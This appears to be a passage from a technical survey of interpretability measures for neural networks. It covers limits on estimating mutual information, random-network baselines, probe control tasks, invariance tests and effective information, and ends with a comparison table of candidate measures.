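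Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief geometries in Gemma-2-9B, a language model in which no such structure had been planted. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Levinson looked for groups of features whose combined activity filled a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, as beliefs about a few hidden states would.

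Such shapes can also arise when separate features respond to different contexts without representing a mixture of possibilities. Levinson therefore tested whether position within the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five of 13 candidate groups passed at least one of two tests, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. The steering results were less conclusive, because the random groups scored as high as 0.358 and their scores overlapped with those of most candidate groups.

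Only one group both passed a prediction test and steered the model better than every random group, with a score of 0.419. Its corners seemed to correspond to first, second and third person, but an independent model could not reliably recognise the second-person corner. The group also passed the prediction test only near the corners. A single feature predicted better in the interior, where a belief divided between several possibilities should be most useful.

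## Telling a property of the computation from an artefact of measurement

In the search for belief geometries in Gemma-2-9B, the best randomly assembled group of features steered the model nearly as well as the best candidate group. A number computed from a network could always result from something other than the network's computation, such as a small sample, a powerful probe, or an arbitrary choice of coordinates or inputs. Six tests help rule out these other causes, and a quantity can easily pass one test and fail another.

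### Can a sample reveal the value?

Suppose we draw 60,000 samples of a variable and all of them are different. The variable might have a trillion equally likely values, which gives an entropy of 40 bits, or it might have 10¹⁰⁰, which gives 332 bits. Repeats are so unlikely in both cases that we cannot tell from the sample which is true.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, turned this problem into a theorem. Take any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. If N is at least 50, then with a probability of at least 96% the bound that the method returns is no greater than

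2 ln N + 5 nats.

For 60,000 samples this is 27 nats, or 39 bits. Certifying 100 bits would take more than 90 trillion samples.

The proof constructs a lookalike of the true distribution that keeps the probabilities of the kN² most common values, where k is a constant, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over another kN² values. A rare value almost never appears twice in N samples from either distribution, so the pattern of repeats looks the same. But the lookalike has at most 2kN² values, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²) nats. A method that is right about the lookalike must return no more than this, and it will usually do the same for the true distribution. The limit also applies to mutual information between discrete variables, which cannot exceed the entropy of either one.

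The theorem rules out guarantees, but an estimate without a guarantee may still be accurate. The theorem also matters little for information about a ten-valued label, which is at most 3.3 bits, and much more for the information between two wide layers, which can be hundreds of bits.

Many researchers estimate mutual information by training a network to distinguish real pairs (x, y) from pairs matched at random. The best-known version, MINE, includes the average of an exponential over random pairs. A few very rare pairs can dominate that average, and a sample will usually miss them. Song and Ermon (2019) proved in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that even with a perfect network, the variance of the estimate is at least about eᴵ/n for n random pairs and a true value of I nats. If the true value is 20 nats (29 bits), getting this bound down to 1 takes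 about 485 million pairs.

Song and Ermon also proposed three self-consistency tests that work without knowing the true value.

- **Independence.** The estimate is zero for independent variables.
- **Data processing.** Processing the variables does not raise the estimate, and appending a processed copy of a variable to the original does not change it.
- **Additivity.** Two independent copies of the same pair of variables give twice the estimate.

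None of the estimators that Song and Ermon tried passed all three tests on images. Estimators that model probability densities did badly when mutual information was low, and those that score pairs failed additivity when it was high. *MINDE* (2023), a later method based on diffusion models, did well on all three with handwritten digits, and *MIST* (2025) applied the same tests to an estimator trained on examples. But an estimator that always returns zero, or always returns half the true value, also passes every test. Halving every estimate would not change the average degrees of redundancy (r̄) and vulnerability (v̄), because they are ratios. Real errors do not fully cancel, because they are usually much larger for a whole layer than for a single neuron.

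Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared six estimators of three broad types and found that each type was the best in some settings, so no estimator can be trusted without checking. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, are more optimistic. They argue that the number of samples required depends on how many underlying dimensions carry the dependence, not on the total number of dimensions in the data. On synthetic data with 500 dimensions per variable, they got reliable estimates from as few as 256 samples. Their protocol repeats the estimate on smaller subsets of the data, checks whether the value drifts with sample size, and reports a confidence interval or flags the result as unreliable. The protocol is a sensible minimum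 for work on hidden layers, although nobody knows in advance whether a given layer's dependence is low-dimensional.

*Shannon observables* avoids sampling error by treating the training images as the whole population, but even exact ratios can mislead. Early in training, v̄ in the autoencoder's smaller bottlenecks briefly rose to about 1 and then fell far below it. During this period, the total information was below one bit in some runs. Gutknecht and colleagues suggest that a few neurons may have deviated from a constant value on only a few images, which would make the little remaining information look unique to those neurons.

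Passing this test shows only that the measured value is correct. For example, the information between the input and each layer in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's tanh network is exactly 12 bits, but we can't infer anything from this about what the network learned.

### Would an untrained network score as well?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found small regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

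*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. In its simplest demonstration, which uses BERT with entirely random weights, several principal components of the activations correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. The paper also cites reports that sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and other causal methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks.

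The probe still succeeds after a correction for multiple comparisons has removed the chance correlations, because random layers preserve much of the information in their input. That information includes which words a review contains, and some of those words indicate its sentiment. Beating chance is therefore not enough to show what a network has learned.

The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on B randomised versions of the network and compute

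p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three probing tasks, using 100 random versions for each.

| Task and model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random versions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews, BERT | Every layer much better | No layer distinguishable |
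| Parts of speech, BERT | Clearly better | Only the middle layers better |
| Coordinates of places, Pythia-160m | Clearly better | Final layers better |

The results depend on what one randomises. In the third task, the random versions kept the trained embeddings of the place names, so comparing them with the trained network isolates what the later layers learned. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the last random layer but rose slightly with the trained layers. Randomising the embeddings as well would test whether training made any difference. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe can fit arbitrary answers, and rotating the activations tests whether a result depends on the coordinates.

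A trained network may also contain the information even if it fails to beat random versions of itself. The sentiment experiment used 1,000 sentences, and the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. A larger sample might have made that advantage detectable.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses a different worry, that the probe may memorise the answers. In its control task for parts of speech, every word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence. The tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The paper defines selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

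| Probe on the first layer of ELMo | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe hardly improves on the linear one, but it memorises far better. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer because the identity of each word is easier to read there.

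Pimentel and colleagues object that a control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random tag never changes, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a more serious problem. Accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes used representations from a random model instead of a trained one. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so selectivity does not cleanly separate the two. Voita and Titov proposed a replacement in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the representation, including the bits for the probe, so they do not need to tune the probe for selectivity. Even so, control tasks remain a standard baseline, and the interpretability survey *Understanding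 AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents them as one.

Gutknecht and colleagues leave null models for r̄ and v̄ to future work. For the digit classifiers, the values at the start of training provide a partial baseline, and both averages changed from them. The autoencoder needs a better baseline, because random binary codes also produce high redundancy and almost no vulnerability in wide layers.

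A quantity that beats a suitable baseline reflects something about the trained network. Later layers may still ignore it.

### Recovering an answer known in advance

Another way to check a measure is to apply it where the right answer is known. For mutual information, one can draw a digit at random and independently choose two different photographs of it. If each photograph identifies the digit without error, their mutual information is exactly the entropy of the digit, which is about 3.3 bits for ten equally likely digits. Foresti and colleagues extended this idea to other dependences between real images, so that estimators can be tested on realistic data with a known answer.

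r̄ and v̄ give the expected values for copies, exclusive-ors, unique encodings and the Hamming code, and v̄ detected the robustness that one-neuron dropout built into the digit classifiers. But the averages cannot tell a mixture of pure synergy and pure redundancy from a unique encoding, which is a clear failure to recover what was built in.

None of these cases is a network with a known algorithm. The belief-state experiments come closer. The researchers defined the process that the network had to predict, and they knew the ideal beliefs but not how the network would compute them. A stronger test of r̄ and v̄ would use a network with hand-set weights or one that researchers had fully reverse-engineered. Gutknecht and colleagues write that the averages do not identify the mechanisms behind an encoding, and suggest combining them with circuit analysis.

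The "known answer" may also not be unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two units, A and B, each copy an input bit X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If an explanation is a set of units that reproduces the output when every other unit is fixed at 0, then A alone, B alone, and both together are all correct. A preference for small circuits does not decide between A and B, because they are interchangeable. According to the paper, this ambiguity is a deeper problem than false positives, and larger samples cannot solve it.

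Here the averages have an advantage over a search for a single true circuit. With A and B as sources and the output as target, r̄ is 2 and v̄ is 0, which correctly describes two interchangeable copies without singling out either one.

### Predicting what a change will do

An observable that describes the computation should help predict what happens when someone changes the network. It should also predict this better than simpler scores do, or there is little reason to compute it.

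In the two-copy circuit, the damage from fixing A depends on the value chosen. Fixing A at 0 has no effect, because B still carries the input. Fixing A at 1 makes the output 1 whatever the input, which is wrong half the time if X is a fair coin flip. The vulnerability of A is zero in both cases, which is correct as a statement about information, since B still reveals X. But the output unit cannot switch to using only B, so fixing A can still cause errors.

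Richer interventions can also distinguish between explanations. If we fix A at 0 and set X to 1, the explanation that uses only A predicts an output of 0, but the output is 1. The explanation that uses only B fails when we fix A at 1 and set X to 0. Only the explanation that uses both units predicts the output for every setting of either unit.

The best evidence of this kind for v̄ is the silencing experiment in the digit classifiers, although it did not include the strongest simple alternative, damage on the training images. r̄ has not been tested in a comparable way. Such a test matters because, in the Mess3 transformer, the map that best decoded the model's beliefs was almost useless for steering it.

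A prediction can also succeed for a reason other than the one proposed. The "synergistic" attention heads, for example, may matter because they are in the middle layers. And if removing a component has little effect, that doesn't prove the component was idle, since other components may compensate for its loss. Passing the test is therefore evidence about the interventions the researchers tried, on the inputs they used.

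### One function, two algorithms

A good observable should stay the same when only the description of a network changes, and should change when the network computes the same outputs in a different way. The analysis that Karasan tested on rotated language models fails the first requirement.

The two halves conflict, because replacing one algorithm with another that gives the same outputs is a function-preserving change. A quantity that is invariant under every such change therefore depends only on the function and cannot distinguish between algorithms that compute it.

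Parity is a simple example. Let the input be three fair coin flips, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each 0 or 1, and let the output be 1 if the number of 1s is odd. One circuit computes x₁ xor x₂, keeps x₃, and then takes the xor of the two. Another counts the 1s with three units, which output 1 if there are at least one, two or three 1s respectively. Its output is the first unit minus the second plus the third. Both circuits give the right answer for all eight inputs.

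The counting circuit could also store the count in four units, one for each count from 0 to 3, with only the matching unit active. This seems to be the same algorithm with a different encoding. We can compare the middle layers of all three versions, taking the units as sources and the parity as target.

| Quantity in the middle layer | Chain | Counting, "at least" units | Counting, one unit per count |
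|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the parity | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| r̄ | 0 | 0.46 | 1.37 |
| v̄ | 2 | 1.56 | 0 |
| Information about the count | 1.31 bits | 1.81 bits | 1.81 bits |
| Information about x₁ xor x₂ | 1 bit | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits |

Information about the parity does not distinguish the algorithms. The averages r̄ and v̄ differ between the algorithms, but they differ even more between the two versions of the counting circuit, so a difference in these averages is not enough to conclude that two networks use different algorithms.

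In the last two rows, the information that the whole layer carries about an intermediate quantity is the same in both notations for counting and different in the chain, as we would want. This suggests a practical compromise of requiring invariance under redescriptions and then measuring information about the steps that distinguish the candidate algorithms.

This approach works only if someone thinks of the count or x₁ xor x₂ as a candidate and the layers discard information. If each circuit carried the three input bits forward, as a transformer's residual stream might, every version would have complete information about both intermediate quantities. A predictor of limited power, such as a logistic one, could still distinguish the chain from the counting circuit, because it can extract the full bit of x₁ xor x₂ from the chain but not from the counting circuit, even with the input bits added.

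A layer can also carry information that the circuit doesn't use. If we added to the chain circuit a unit that stores the count but has no outgoing connections, the layer would carry all 1.81 bits about the count, but the circuit would still compute the parity in a chain. An intervention would show that the unit is unused, because changing its activation would not affect the output.

In theory, the learning coefficient meets both parts of the requirement better, but current estimates of it in large models lack its invariance. The coefficient is also a single number that does not identify which algorithm a network uses.

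### Which inputs should count?

Most information measures depend on the inputs as well as the network. An exclusive-or unit with two fair coins as inputs has r̄ = 0 and v̄ = 2. If each coin shows 1 only a tenth of the time, r̄ rises to 0.62 and v̄ falls to 1.38, although the unit is the same. Each coin is now usually 0, so either one alone partly predicts the output.

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, consider such dependence a weakness. They argue that a network's ability to generalise concerns inputs that it has not seen, so a measure should capture what stays the same across datasets. Their alternative is effective information, the mutual information between two neighbouring layers when noise replaces the first layer's normal activity:

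EI = I(L₁;L₂), with every unit in L₁ set independently to a uniformly random value.

Effective information is computed by feeding random values into the layer and sorting the activations into bins. For a single connection with an S-shaped activation function, effective information is low when the weight is small, because the receiving unit barely responds. It peaks at a moderate weight, then falls as the receiving unit saturates.

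They also measure each connection in isolation and sum the results to get the layer's "sensitivity". Sensitivity minus effective information is the layer's "degeneracy", the information lost because several connections overlap at the same units. Like the redundancy-synergy index, degeneracy compares separate contributions with a joint one.

Independent noise helps distinguish causes from correlates, which mutual information measured on real data cannot do. Suppose two units are always equal on real data, but only one connects to the next layer. Measured on that data, both units have the same mutual information with the next layer. With independent noise, only the connected unit shares information with it.

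The experiments used very small networks. One classified flowers from four measurements, and the other classified the digits 0 to 4 from images reduced to 5 × 5 pixels. Each task had three runs, and each measurement used ten million noise samples. Effective information changed most when the loss was falling fastest and was roughly flat while the networks overfitted. When Marrow and colleagues added redundant hidden layers to the digit network, the sensitivity and degeneracy of those layers hardly changed during training. These patterns are suggestive, but a measure can change during learning without explaining generalisation.

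The argument for independence from the data is also incomplete, because how well a network generalises depends on which inputs it receives. A digit classifier may be excellent on new digits and useless on pictures of clothes, even though its weights and effective information are the same in both cases.

Uniform noise can also put a layer into states that never occur in use. If two binary units always agree on real data, and the next unit outputs 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise, then the next unit is always 0 in practice. Its effective information is still one bit, the maximum for a binary unit. That figure reflects what the connections could do and would be misleading as a description of the network's behaviour in use.

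Whether noise is uniform also depends on the coordinates. If an activation is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, its square is not, so someone who describes the unit by its squared activation would inject different noise. ReLU activations have no upper limit, so the experimenter must also choose the range of the noise.

The exact mutual information between continuous deterministic layers is usually infinite, so the measure relies on bins, which are another arbitrary choice. For a unit that passes its input on unchanged, effective information is 3 bits with 8 bins and 6 bits with 64. Marrow and colleagues found that the number of bins changed the height of their single-connection curves but not the shape, and they recommend keeping the number fixed. Even then, effective information still depends on scale. If we double a ReLU unit's activation and halve its outgoing weight, but keep the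 same noise range and 8 bins, the next unit's activation reaches only half of the bins. Effective information then falls from 3 bits to 2, although the network's function has not changed.

Whether a measured value should change with the inputs depends on the claim. Researchers should measure with digits to support a claim about how a network processes digits, but they can reasonably use noise for a claim about its wiring. They should state which kind of claim they are making before they measure, then vary the inputs to check that the value changes or stays constant, as the claim requires.

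### How the candidates have fared

No candidate has passed all six tests. The last column gives the source of the inputs, since neither answer is a failure in itself.

| Quantity | Estimation | Baselines | Known answers | Intervention | Description | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information between input and layer | Passed in tiny or coarse networks | Failed where layers lose nothing | Binned estimates failed | Not faced | Passed for invertible changes; often blind to algorithm | Data |
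| Usable information | Passed for simple readers | Mixed | Passed for ordering video frames | Mixed | Passed for affine changes if weights are unrestricted | Data |
| Individual information atoms | Passed for a few coarse neurons | Partly faced | Rules disagree | Confounded with layer position | Failed under mixing | Data |
| r̄ and v̄ | Passed in small layers | Random codes match wide layers | Passed on codes, missed mixtures | v̄ passed once; r̄ not faced | Failed under mixing | Data |
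| Belief-state geometry | Passed for known processes | Mixed | Passed | Depends on the fitting method | Passed for affine changes; blind to algorithm | Data |
| Learning coefficient | Failed in large models | Not faced | Passed in toy cases | Weak | Exact value passed; estimates failed | Data |
| Effective information | Tiny networks only | Not faced | Partly, with redundant layers | Not faced | Failed under rescaling | Noise |
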